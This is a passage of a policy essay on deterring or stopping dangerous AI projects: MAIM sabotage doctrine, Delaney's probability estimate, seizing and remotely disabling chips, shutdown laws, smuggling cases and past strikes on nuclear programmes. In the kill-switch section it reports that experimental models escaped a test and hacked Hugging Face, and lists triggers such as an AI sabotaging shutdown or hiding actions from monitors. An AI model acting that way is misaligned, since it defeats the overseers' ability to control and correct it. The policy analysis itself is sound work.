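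The name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), under which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Each side therefore needs weapons that would survive a surprise attack, known as a "second-strike" capability. A state with such weapons can wait to see whether an alarm is false, because it could still retaliate if the attack were real.

Under MAIM, a state would act before its rival built superintelligence, because it might have no chance to act afterwards. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) accepts this difference and compares MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney had also objected that retaliation would be unreliable and that a victim might not know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor a known attacker, since a developer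 can fear sabotage without knowing who will commit it.

That answers the objection about attribution, but it also shows why MAIM would be less stable than MAD. A government that thinks a rival is nearly finished cannot safely wait for better information. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls MAIM "a sort of hyperactive Mutually Assured Destruction", with a constant danger of pre-emptive action.

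MAIM is also mainly deterrence by denial, which discourages an act by making it likely to fail, whereas MAD is deterrence by punishment, which threatens harm greater than any gain from the act. RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr see a weakness in denial here, because halting a programme "would entail essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack" (quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja). A government that would lose its programme either way may as well carry on and hope that the attack fails.

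A little arithmetic shows how serious this is. Let V be the value a government puts on winning the race, c the cost of the project, and s the chance that sabotage stops it for good. Racing then pays if

(1 − s) × V > c

If winning is worth a hundred times the project's cost, sabotage must succeed more than 99% of the time to make racing not worthwhile. Suppose rivals also threaten a punishment that they will inflict whether or not the project survives. Racing is then worthwhile if (1 − s) × V > c + P, where s is the probability that sabotage succeeds, V is the value of winning, c is the project's cost, and P is the harm the punishment does to the government. If sabotage works half the time, P must be at least 49 times the project's cost to remove the incentive to race, and a threat on that scale is hard to distinguish from a threat of war.

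Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a government determined to race. That government would have to spend money protecting its project, which would leave less for research. By refusing inspections and ignoring milder attacks, it would also reveal its intentions and give others grounds for stronger action. These are reasonable arguments for using sabotage to slow a project and learn about its owner, but deterrence requires the owner to choose not to race. Hendrycks and Khoja believe it would make that choice, because no state would pursue dominance regardless of the consequences if it expected such a response.

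How well the threat of sabotage deters leaders depends heavily on what they think they would gain by winning. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a full-speed intelligence recursion would probably escape control. A leader who agreed would consider V, the value of winning, low or even negative, and a modest threat would be enough to deter them. A leader who expected to stay in control would be far harder to deter, so the threat works best on governments that already have other reasons to hold back.

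### Delaney's estimate

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the AI policy institute IAPS, reduces the case for MAIM to three claims and gives each a probability. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. For simplicity, he treats the United States as the leader and China as the state deciding whether to attack, though he notes that Russia may have more reason to attack because it cannot otherwise compete.

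1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
2. If so, China attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months (about 60%).
3. If both are true, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying the three gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%, which he describes as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months. But his second claim already counts only attacks that cause six months' delay, so by his definitions the chance of such a delay is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. The 25% is the chance that the United States also gives way. The remaining 17% covers cases where China does serious damage and the United States does not back down, including the outcomes most likely to end in war.

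Lowering each of these guesses by ten percentage points reduces the result to 15%, and raising each by ten increases it to 39%. Delaney recognises that the claims depend on one another, because China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation. The calculation leaves out the best case for MAIM, in which the United States expects an attack and never races.

#### Would China expect to be overpowered?

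Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion could turn a lead of months into one that nobody could close. Even so, Delaney doubts that an early superintelligence could disable all of China's nuclear weapons before China noticed, and dozens of surviving warheads would be enough to deter an attack. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, warns that a country with human-level AI might attack its rivals before they could build their own. The traditional safeguard against such an attack is also the ability to retaliate with surviving nuclear weapons.

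*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also doubts that a technical lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI) would bring dominance by itself. AGI here means AI that matches human performance on a wide variety of tasks. A state would still have to apply it to particular problems more cheaply than the alternatives, which could sometimes prove unworkable. This argument is good for human-level AI but weaker for superintelligence, which might itself solve many of the problems of application.

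Delaney's first claim, however, depends on what Chinese leaders believe. According to Delaney, influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. CNAS likewise finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the central goal it is in Silicon Valley. Hendrycks and Khoja expect China's intelligence analysts to see the danger as clearly as American ones do. Spies can report what a rival is building, but predicting what an unprecedented technology will do is much harder.

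#### Would China attack?

China's motive for sabotage would come from a commitment problem. The United States could promise not to use superintelligence against China, but once it was dominant, nobody could hold it to that promise. Delaney considers whether American developers could train their AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any successor that lacked this safeguard. He doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit, and China would also need a way to verify that the safeguard was in place.

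Several things might still deter China. It might expect to catch up by copying or stealing American models, although it would then need enough chips to compete. It would certainly fear retaliation. AI data centres also serve the wider economy and the armed forces, so an attack on them could seem broader than China intended. Delaney observes that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars.

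Governments are used to cyberattacks, but a missile strike on another power's civilian computers would break established norms. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms follow strategic realities, and that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. That may be true, but nuclear rivals accepted MAD only after building large arsenals, and an AI race might not allow that much time. Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest that seeking dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", and current law is closer to their view, since a training run is not an armed attack.

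Delaney's six-month threshold makes his second claim harder to satisfy, because the covert, deniable attacks that China is most likely to try are also the easiest for a developer to recover from. Missiles would be more likely to cause a long delay, but Delaney thinks China is much less likely to use them. He notes that attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if a war over Taiwan had already begun.

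#### Would the United States back down?

Delaney expects a settlement mainly because American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China. China could make a settlement easier by accepting limits on its own AI. Washington could also avoid seeming to give in by saying that it was slowing down because of its own safety worries.

On the other hand, American leaders might regard any concession as weakness. They might also doubt the threats, since China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them. Beijing could gain credibility by starting with small attacks, but each would give Washington time to protect its projects and prepare to retaliate. Delaney notes that if Washington wanted to keep racing, it could promise severe retaliation in advance. Both governments would then have made public commitments that would be hard to abandon.

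### Seven conditions for deterrence

Delaney considers what governments would do, while MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, describes what any deterrent needs to succeed. It draws on *Understanding Deterrence* by Mazarr, one of the three RAND critics. A "red line" here is the act that would trigger a response.

| Condition | Does MAIM meet it, according to Abecassis? |
|---|---|
| A state cannot do the forbidden thing without crossing the red line | Doubtful |
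| Others can see when a state crosses the line | No |
| Governments can state the line clearly | No |
| The target believes that the threat can be carried out | Doubtful, because sabotage probably only delays |
| The target believes that the threat will be carried out | Doubtful for open attacks |
| The threatened cost exceeds the possible gain | Probably not, unless the punishment goes beyond AI |
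| The target weighs costs and benefits | Uncertain, since fear could make leaders cautious or reckless |

#### Red lines that nobody can see

Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at fully automated research by thousands of AI systems. Abecassis thinks this is the last moment to react. A model that writes software well is also useful for AI research, so a developer could have nearly everything it needed for a recursion without doing anything forbidden. It could then hand over research to AI a little at a time, so that no single step seemed to justify an attack.

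Setting the line at an earlier capability would not solve the problem, because even developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at a particular task. Developers can also improve a model considerably after training by giving it better tools. A foreign government would have to judge both the model's ability and these later gains from outside.

Abecassis adds that a recursion might be over before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have it lasting months or years, which would leave time to act. They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested where that threshold lies. Delaney makes a similar point about Russian aircraft, which NATO deters without saying exactly when it would shoot one down.

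Both examples involve acts that the defender can usually see. If a cyberattack shut down the power grid, the only uncertainty would be whether it was severe enough to warrant retaliation. With AI research, a government might not know where the line is or whether its rival has crossed it. Vague red lines work much better when the defender can still retaliate after they are crossed, and a government that waited to find out might have no effective response left.

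#### Acting on poor intelligence

Jason Ross Arnold, another critic, warns that governments cannot see a rival's progress well and that a sudden advance could surprise them. Even good intelligence also produces many false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one large AI project in twenty is a recursion, and that intelligence agencies correctly identify 90% of recursions and wrongly flag 10% of other projects. Out of a hundred projects, they would flag 4.5 recursions and 9.5 harmless projects, so about two alarms in three would be false.

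Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would create this danger, with or without MAIM. They are right if governments would attack anyway, because agreed steps and inspections would then make a mistaken attack less likely and less destructive. But if governments would otherwise hold back, preparing them to attack and telling them their survival depends on it adds a danger. The reply therefore depends on Delaney's second claim, which he rates at only 60%.

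Inspections would reduce the number of false alarms, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a government needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but must make a believable threat to get inspections. It could avoid this problem by threatening things that have no clear link to dangerous AI, which he compares to blackmail. A gentler alternative would be for both sides to accept inspections because each fears an attack by the other, which would require only enough shared alarm to begin talking.

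#### Delay or denial

Abecassis expects sabotage to slow a project without stopping it, because developers watch their training runs closely, can return to an earlier checkpoint, and spread their hardware over several places and operators. He also cites tabletop exercises simulating an AI race, in which players acting as the American and Chinese governments often sabotaged each other. He had yet to see even open attacks halt AI development in these games, though he admits the sample is small. The outcome of such a game also depends partly on what its designers assume about rebuilding.

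Hendrycks and Khoja are more optimistic about sabotage. They argue that the most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware that is difficult to hide or bury, that most laboratories have lax security, and that a powerful state could block the chip supply chain "for months or years". But blocking the supply chain would still only cause a delay, and estimates of the delay from destroying compute alone also run to a few years. The two sides disagree more about whether a delay is enough than about what sabotage can do.

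How much sabotage helps depends on which danger it is supposed to prevent. If China is six months behind and sets the American project back by a year, the United States no longer gets superintelligence first and alone. A delay longer than the leader's advantage can therefore prevent dominance, at least until the leader pulls ahead again. Delay does much less to prevent loss of control, since somebody still builds the system, perhaps in a greater hurry. Sabotage would reduce that risk only if governments used the extra time to make AI safer or to agree on limits.

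Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals could detect those activities more easily and would have longer to respond, but some of the benefits of advanced AI would come later. His proposal is close to the compute limits in MIRI's treaty drafts. It would also require states to threaten rivals over facilities that have many peaceful uses, long before anyone could show that the facilities are dangerous.

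He ends by asking why, if sabotage is the natural response to a rival's AI, governments have done so little beyond restricting chip exports. The question deserves more attention from supporters of MAIM. Perhaps leaders do not yet believe superintelligence is near. They may also have judged that an attack would do them more harm than good, which would count more heavily against MAIM. Covert sabotage may also have taken place unnoticed.

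### The incentive to strike first

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players would do best by cooperating but each gains by betraying the other. In Root's first version, the two governments act only once, and both choose sabotage even though mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth.

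Suppose, for illustration, that each government gets 3 points if neither sabotages the other and 1 point if both do. If only one commits sabotage, it gets 5 points and its victim gets 0. Each government gets more points by committing sabotage whatever the other does, so both do it and get 1 point each instead of 3.

Cooperation becomes possible if the game continues. Let d be the chance, after each round, that there will be another, and suppose that any sabotage ends cooperation for good. Restraint earns 3 ÷ (1 − d) points on average, while immediate sabotage earns 5 + d ÷ (1 − d), so restraint is at least as good when d is 50% or more. A government that expects the next breakthrough to settle the rivalry would put d close to zero. Restraint therefore becomes harder as AGI approaches, and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the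 race will intensify at that stage.

Root's result supports the prediction that rivals will sabotage each other, but it also shows that doing so could slow growth. Hendrycks and colleagues might accept slower growth if it also slowed progress toward superintelligence. A government that wanted AI mainly for medicine or economic growth would probably find that outcome much less attractive.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), the latter also one of the three RAND critics, propose a strategy called AGI Rideout, which differs from MAIM on whether states should protect their AI. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against rapidly improving AI-enabled weapons. A country that expected to survive a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to attack, and a rival would gain less by attacking a resilient industry. Under MAIM, the same preparations could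 look like an attempt to escape deterrence.

Resilience is the better policy if the main danger is that frightened governments will start a war. But it does little about an AI that escapes its developer's control, and it would make that developer harder to stop. Delaney's comparison of possible outcomes reflects the same disagreement. People who think AI safety needs a long pause may accept some risk of war to get one, but those who put more weight on the harm of nuclear war, or who expect safety research to succeed without a pause, have good reason not to.

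### The CNAS report and the reaction to it

CNAS published its report on 27 August 2026. Its author, Jacob Stokes, is a former White House official who works on Indo-Pacific security. He assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and examines the choices this would create for Washington and Beijing, including those each would face if the other were about to reach AGI first.

CNAS makes nine recommendations to American policymakers, none of which is to bomb a data centre. One is to hold a scenario exercise on when and how Washington might step in to keep China from building AGI. In such an exercise, officials work through an imagined crisis to see what information they lack and where their plans fail. Others include diplomatic talks on AI with China, better tracking of progress towards AGI, and preparations to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first.

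The report discusses attacks as options. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes a passage about trying to "sabotage the leading state's AGI systems" by physical infiltration or cyberattack. Stokes writes that a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He puts missiles and bombs last and calls them the most dangerous option, with the greatest risk of escalation. Because "the leading state" could be either country, the quoted passage reads more like a description of what a government might do if it were behind than advice to attack.

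Several headlines misrepresented this as a proposal for air strikes. TechRadar claimed in its headline that a former Obama official had told the United States to bomb Chinese data centres. It also wrote that the report presents AGI as inevitable, although CNAS expressly declines to judge whether or when AGI will emerge. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, on the technology site Futurism, used a more cautious headline and correctly mentioned drills in the summary beneath it. *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (OECD, 2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, called the strikes a "recommendation". The OECD warns readers not to treat such entries as its official view.

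Stokes wants more than a discussion, however. At an online event on 3 September, he said that American agencies, including the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency, should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. That is an early step in preparing to use force, though it falls well short of recommending an attack.

*Military strikes on China's data centers*, an article in the state-run Chinese newspaper Global Times, compared talk of attacking civilian infrastructure to terrorism and warned that such ideas could pass from think tanks into official policy. It noted that both countries have nuclear weapons and acknowledged that Stokes himself had spoken of the danger of escalation. Its best argument was that if one country may call another's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a strategic threat and attack them, every country's infrastructure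 becomes less safe.

TechRadar raised a similar objection from the Western side, arguing that if the United States may bomb Chinese data centres because it does not trust China with AGI, China could claim the same right against American ones. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, since their regime is mutual and they expect China to act against an American bid for dominance. TechRadar also asked how anyone would verify that China had AGI. This is the problem of invisible red lines again, and CNAS's proposal for better tracking partly addresses it.

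A scenario exercise could help with these questions if its designers did not assume the answers. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes such exercises at RAND, in which participants led by a simulated National Security Advisor work out the implications of an imagined AI crisis. CNAS doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance, so its own exercise should include a version in which China builds AGI first and gains little from it.

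Beijing has also learned from the proposal that people close to Washington are considering an intervention. Under MAIM, this warning would be useful if Beijing also knew what would trigger an intervention. CNAS leaves that question to the exercise, so for now Beijing has a reason to protect or hide its projects but no clear idea of what to avoid.

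## Seizing compute instead of destroying it

A government that seizes an AI project's chips can return them if the project turns out not to be dangerous. Seizure is also less likely than bombing to kill anyone or start a war, provided the government can lawfully reach the chips.

A government can close or take over a data centre on its own territory. It can confiscate chips from smugglers or have a shipment stopped abroad. Under a treaty, owners might move their chips to sites that inspectors monitor.

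| Form | Who has the power? | What does the owner lose? | What does the owner keep? | Can it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing or taking over a domestic site | The state where the site stands | Use of the site, and sometimes possession | Staff, code, and weights stored elsewhere | Yes, quickly if the machines are undamaged |
| Confiscating smuggled chips | Police, customs and courts where the chips are | The chips, and often the smugglers' profits | Weights, code, staff, and chips that already got through | Usually only until a court orders forfeiture |
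| Intercepting a shipment abroad | The port state, or the state whose flag the ship flies | Chips in transit | Existing clusters, weights, code and staff | Yes, by releasing the cargo |
| Moving chips to monitored sites | The owner's own government, under a treaty | Unsupervised use | Ownership, permitted uses, weights, code and staff | Yes, and the owner's government could do it by expelling the inspectors |

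A government that seizes a training site also gets the files on its drives, which could include the weights of the model that alarmed it.

### Closing a facility at home

In June 2026 the United States shut down two AI models without seizing or destroying any hardware. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered it to keep all foreign nationals from using them. The department had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards that might help users find and exploit software flaws. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) puts the deadline for complying at 90 minutes. Maldonado's *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) explains that Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it could not check its users' nationality in real time.

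Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The department lifted it after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic kept its chips and weights throughout, and its other models stayed online. The episode is good evidence that a government can quickly stop public use of a model if the company obeys, but much weaker evidence about training, since the order covered access to two finished models.

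Export law was an awkward basis for the order. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that neither the statute nor the regulations establish that access to a model is an export. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, called the order "a standardless export letter based on contested technical facts". The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* points out that only ten days before the order, President Trump had told agencies to design a voluntary system for reviewing models before release. Anthropic says in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in statute, and that it had received only verbal evidence of the problem.

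A president who wanted to seize the building itself would need firmer legal authority. In April 1952, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Two months later, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he could not do this without authorization from Congress, and the owners got their mills back. The Communications Act lets a president close or take over wire communications facilities during a war or under threat of one, but a training cluster probably doesn't count as one of these facilities. The government would also have to compensate owners for property it took for public use.

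The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill now before Congress, would require AI developers to keep the technical means to slow or stop their most powerful systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed that its experimental models had escaped a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

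According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, grounds for an order would include a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitors, or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. Unintended behaviour that caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage would also qualify. The order would have to be proportionate, so officials might begin by restricting access or cutting the system's compute. The company would carry out the order and would have to preserve the weights, so the shutdown could be reversed, but the dangerous model would still exist.

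The bill would miss some of the projects that worry people most. It covers systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, but only if the developer offers them to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from them. A company that kept a powerful model for its own research apparently would not be covered, nor would a secret military project. The fines are also modest for companies of this size. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) gives the maximum as $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, about a ninth of Anthropic's daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law quickly enough against a cyber intrusion. He also feared that companies would meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety.

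WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze* describes another American proposal, a March 2026 bill that would halt the building and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress regulates AI, but would leave existing clusters running.

Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, British ministers can make emergency regulations that let officials requisition, confiscate or destroy property, with or without compensation. The emergency must threaten serious damage, and the regulations lapse after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament does not approve them. Ministers have no comparable power specific to AI, and proposals to create one have so far lacked government support.

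The Labour MP Alex Sobel, in *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, proposed letting a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system running in it. Operators would have to install the necessary equipment and hold regular drills. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days, and if officials closed a site themselves, its operator could ask the High Court to reverse the decision or award compensation. But the power would apply only after an AI system available to many people or to essential services had helped to compromise an important network, so a model still in training would not trigger it.

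The House of Commons had not considered Sobel's amendment by 3 June 2026. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, later proposed a similar power in the House of Lords and called it a "vital safety net", as ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* reports. The government resisted, saying "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*.

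The European Union's AI Act regulates models rather than data centres. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and to fine a developer that refuses. The Act largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so it offers little basis for stopping a training run. EU cybersecurity law lets national authorities give data-centre operators binding instructions and, as a last resort, suspend some authorisations. Requisitioning a data centre would depend on each member state's emergency law.

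China could take over a cluster under existing law. Its Emergency Response Law lets governments at county level and above requisition equipment and premises in an emergency, and requires them to return the property afterwards. Its defence mobilisation law allows requisition in wartime, and its rules on generative AI let regulators suspend a service. Companies would have little practical chance of stopping the government in court. Domestic powers like these would not help Beijing stop an American project or Washington stop a Chinese one.

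### Confiscation and interception

American officers can confiscate chips being smuggled to China, but only while the chips are within their reach. In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced the results of Operation Gatekeeper in *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Alan Hsu, a Texas businessman, had pleaded guilty to smuggling. He and others had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips in about seven months. Prosecutors alleged that workers in American warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company. The government seized more than $50 million in "Nvidia technologies and cash", which the Department described in the announcement's headline as chips.

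A later case can be used to estimate how many chips that sum would buy. In October 2026 the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced charges against Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian computer company. According to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*, one of his orders was for 27 servers with H100 chips, at about $7.6 million in total. If each server held eight chips, as is usual, the price was about $35,000 per chip, including its share of the server. At that price, $50 million would buy some 1,400 chips, or about a thousandth of the computing power at Colossus 2. The $300 million in the Lui case would buy roughly 8,500.

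Many more chips seem to get through than are seized. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months, twenty times the value of the Gatekeeper seizure. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting billions of dollars' worth of chips. He pleaded not guilty. Such charges may deter other smugglers, but they don't recover chips already running in a Chinese data centre.

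Policy can also change faster than investigations proceed. On the day officials announced Operation Gatekeeper, President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to China (The Wire China, *Chasing the Chip Smugglers*, 2026). Some of the smuggled chips were therefore of a type Chinese customers would soon be able to buy with a licence. Nvidia has since stopped those sales.

Intercepting a shipment abroad depends on other governments. On the high seas, a warship normally needs permission from the state whose flag a vessel flies. Even a successful boarding may achieve nothing if the cargo is legal. In December 2002 Spanish forces stopped the *So San*, which was carrying 15 Scud missiles from North Korea to Yemen. The United States let the delivery continue because no law forbade the sale. The next year it launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, whose members agree to stop cargoes related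 to weapons of mass destruction as far as existing law allows. AI chips have peaceful uses and no treaty bans them, so stopping them would be harder to justify. They are also valuable enough to send by air, which could avoid interception at sea.

Smugglers commonly buy chips through a company in Malaysia or another third country, relabel them and send them on to China. Authorities in those transit countries can act under their own laws. Singapore has charged three men with fraud in a case reportedly linked to chips for DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. Taiwan indicted nine people in September 2026 over exports of Nvidia's B300 chips, according to *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* in Tom's Hardware.

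A Chinese developer can rent chips in a foreign data centre instead of importing them. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the Commerce Department took a first step towards blocking this in November 2026. Cutting off the developer's access removes its compute without moving any chips, and the provider can rent the same machines to someone else. If the developer keeps copies of its weights and code, it can take them to another provider.

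### Switching chips off from a distance

A chip with a built-in off switch would let a government stop a cluster without entering the building. In the simplest design, the chip would shut down when it received a signed command, but an owner could prevent this by disconnecting the cluster from the internet. A licence that expires would be harder to evade. Its issuer would sign a file specifying the chip and how much computation the chip may do. The chip would check the signature against a key fixed in its hardware, count its operations, and stop when the allowance ran out. An owner who cut the connection would receive no new licences.

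Disabling chips by withholding their licences would be easier to reverse than a physical seizure, because the issuer could send a new licence. It would not affect chips already sold without the licensing feature, and a skilled owner might tamper with the hardware. Someone who stole the signing key could issue licences for forbidden work, and someone who broke into the issuer's computers might be able to stop every customer's chips at once.

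American lawmakers have focused on locating chips. One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, that rules out China. A late reply proves much less, because the network may be slow. A government can use location checks to learn that a chip has gone missing, but somebody still has to recover it or switch it off.

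The Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking, though accounts of the bill differ. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, drawing on a press release from a congressional committee on China, reported that the bill required location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that the committee had chosen a lighter version that required neither location tracking nor remote disabling. By early December, Eastland described a requirement for either location tracking or inventory monitoring of exported chips.

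Congressional leaders had by then agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, along with two others restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. None of the three was law yet, and as Eastland describes them, none would require or forbid an off switch. But the committee's version of the bill told the Commerce Department to study further safeguards against misuse and theft, which could bring remote disabling back later.

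Chip makers object even to tracking, which an industry group that includes Nvidia called untested and possibly infeasible. But in late November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its own software, which can report chips' locations for government audits. That weakens the claim that tracking cannot work, although software that a customer runs is easier to remove than a feature of the chip. Nvidia has objected more firmly to off switches, saying in August 2025 that its chips had none and should have none because hackers and hostile states would try to exploit such switches.

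Foreign buyers worry instead that the switch would work as intended. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged tracking and remote-shutdown risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the risks existed. Allies have reason to worry too, since Washington's order on Fable 5 cut off customers worldwide within hours. If buyers turn to chips without an off switch, the United States will lose influence over the projects it most wants to control. A licence that needed the approval of several governments would reassure some buyers, but it would also let one of those governments block a shutdown.

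### What consent added in Libya

Moving chips to monitored sites would need the owner's cooperation, or at least its government's. MIRI's draft treaties would require such moves for any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. No country has tried this. In a comparable case, foreign governments intercepted some of the equipment for Libya's nuclear programme, then removed the rest with Libya's consent.

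Libya was buying its nuclear programme from a smuggling network led by the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan. It had ordered 10,000 centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to concentrate the form of uranium needed for a bomb. In October 2003, acting on American and British intelligence, the German owner of the ship *BBC China* diverted it to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed five containers of centrifuge parts made in Malaysia. The loss was serious, but Libya still had other equipment, its suppliers' designs and its scientists.

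On 19 December 2003 Libya announced it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The following month an American aircraft took about 25 tonnes of documents and equipment to Tennessee, including centrifuge parts and uranium gas. The weapon designs also left Libya that month. In March a ship carried away over 1,000 tonnes more, including the remaining centrifuge equipment and some long-range missiles. Libya kept its scientists, and Britain and the United States helped some of them find civilian work.

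Libya's consent also let inspectors find things that the intelligence services had missed. One container of centrifuge parts had stayed aboard the *BBC China* when officials unloaded the others, and the Libyans reported it themselves after it reached Libya in March 2004. They also described what they had bought and from whom, which let inspectors check the equipment against the orders and helped expose the rest of Khan's network. Bombing the known sites could not have produced that account and might have destroyed records needed to check it.

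Pressure probably helped bring about Libya's consent, though people disagree about how much. American officials credited the interception and the invasion of Iraq. But Libya had sought relief from sanctions for years and had opened secret talks with Britain in March 2003, seven months before the ship reached Taranto. The interception may have mattered most because it showed Libya how much the Americans and British already knew.

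Even with Libya's consent, the removal was incomplete. Investigators later found electronic copies of nuclear weapon designs on computers belonging to Swiss members of Khan's network. Libya had also hidden some chemical weapons, which a new government declared in 2011. Inspectors of an AI project would have the same difficulty finding hidden copies of model weights.

An advanced AI developer would also have more to give up than Libya did. Libya had bought most of its equipment abroad and was struggling to assemble it, so it gave up a programme that might never have worked, and it could expect trade and better relations with the West in return. A leading AI company or government would be handing over machines that already earn money and that its own staff know how to use.

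Libya's later history makes such a bargain harder to offer. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, and the rebels killed him. North Korea's government cited this as a reason to keep its nuclear weapons. A state that believed advanced AI would protect it in the same way would want guarantees that lasted long after it gave up its chips.

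## Strikes on nuclear facilities from Norway to Syria

Governments have attacked nuclear programmes since 1942. No government has destroyed a training cluster to stop an AI project, so these attacks are the closest evidence of what such a strike would achieve. A nuclear programme is easier to stop in one respect, because nobody can copy plutonium the way a developer copies model weights.

A nuclear bomb needs either several kilograms of plutonium or a larger amount of highly enriched uranium. Reactors turn some of their uranium fuel into plutonium, which must then be separated chemically. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosion, from 0.7% in natural uranium to around 90%. A state that loses its reactor can therefore still try to enrich uranium.

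### The heavy-water plant in Norway

German physicists chose heavy water, a rare form of water that slows neutrons, for the reactors they hoped to build. Their only source was the Norsk Hydro plant at Vemork in occupied Norway. British commandos set out to destroy it in 1942 and failed. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* identifies this as the first attempted strike on a nuclear plant. Norwegian saboteurs blew up the production equipment in February 1943, but the Germans repaired it within months. That November, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on the plant and set production back a few more months. The Germans then tried to move the heavy water and related equipment to Germany. In February 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying this cargo, killing 18 people, most of them Norwegian civilians.

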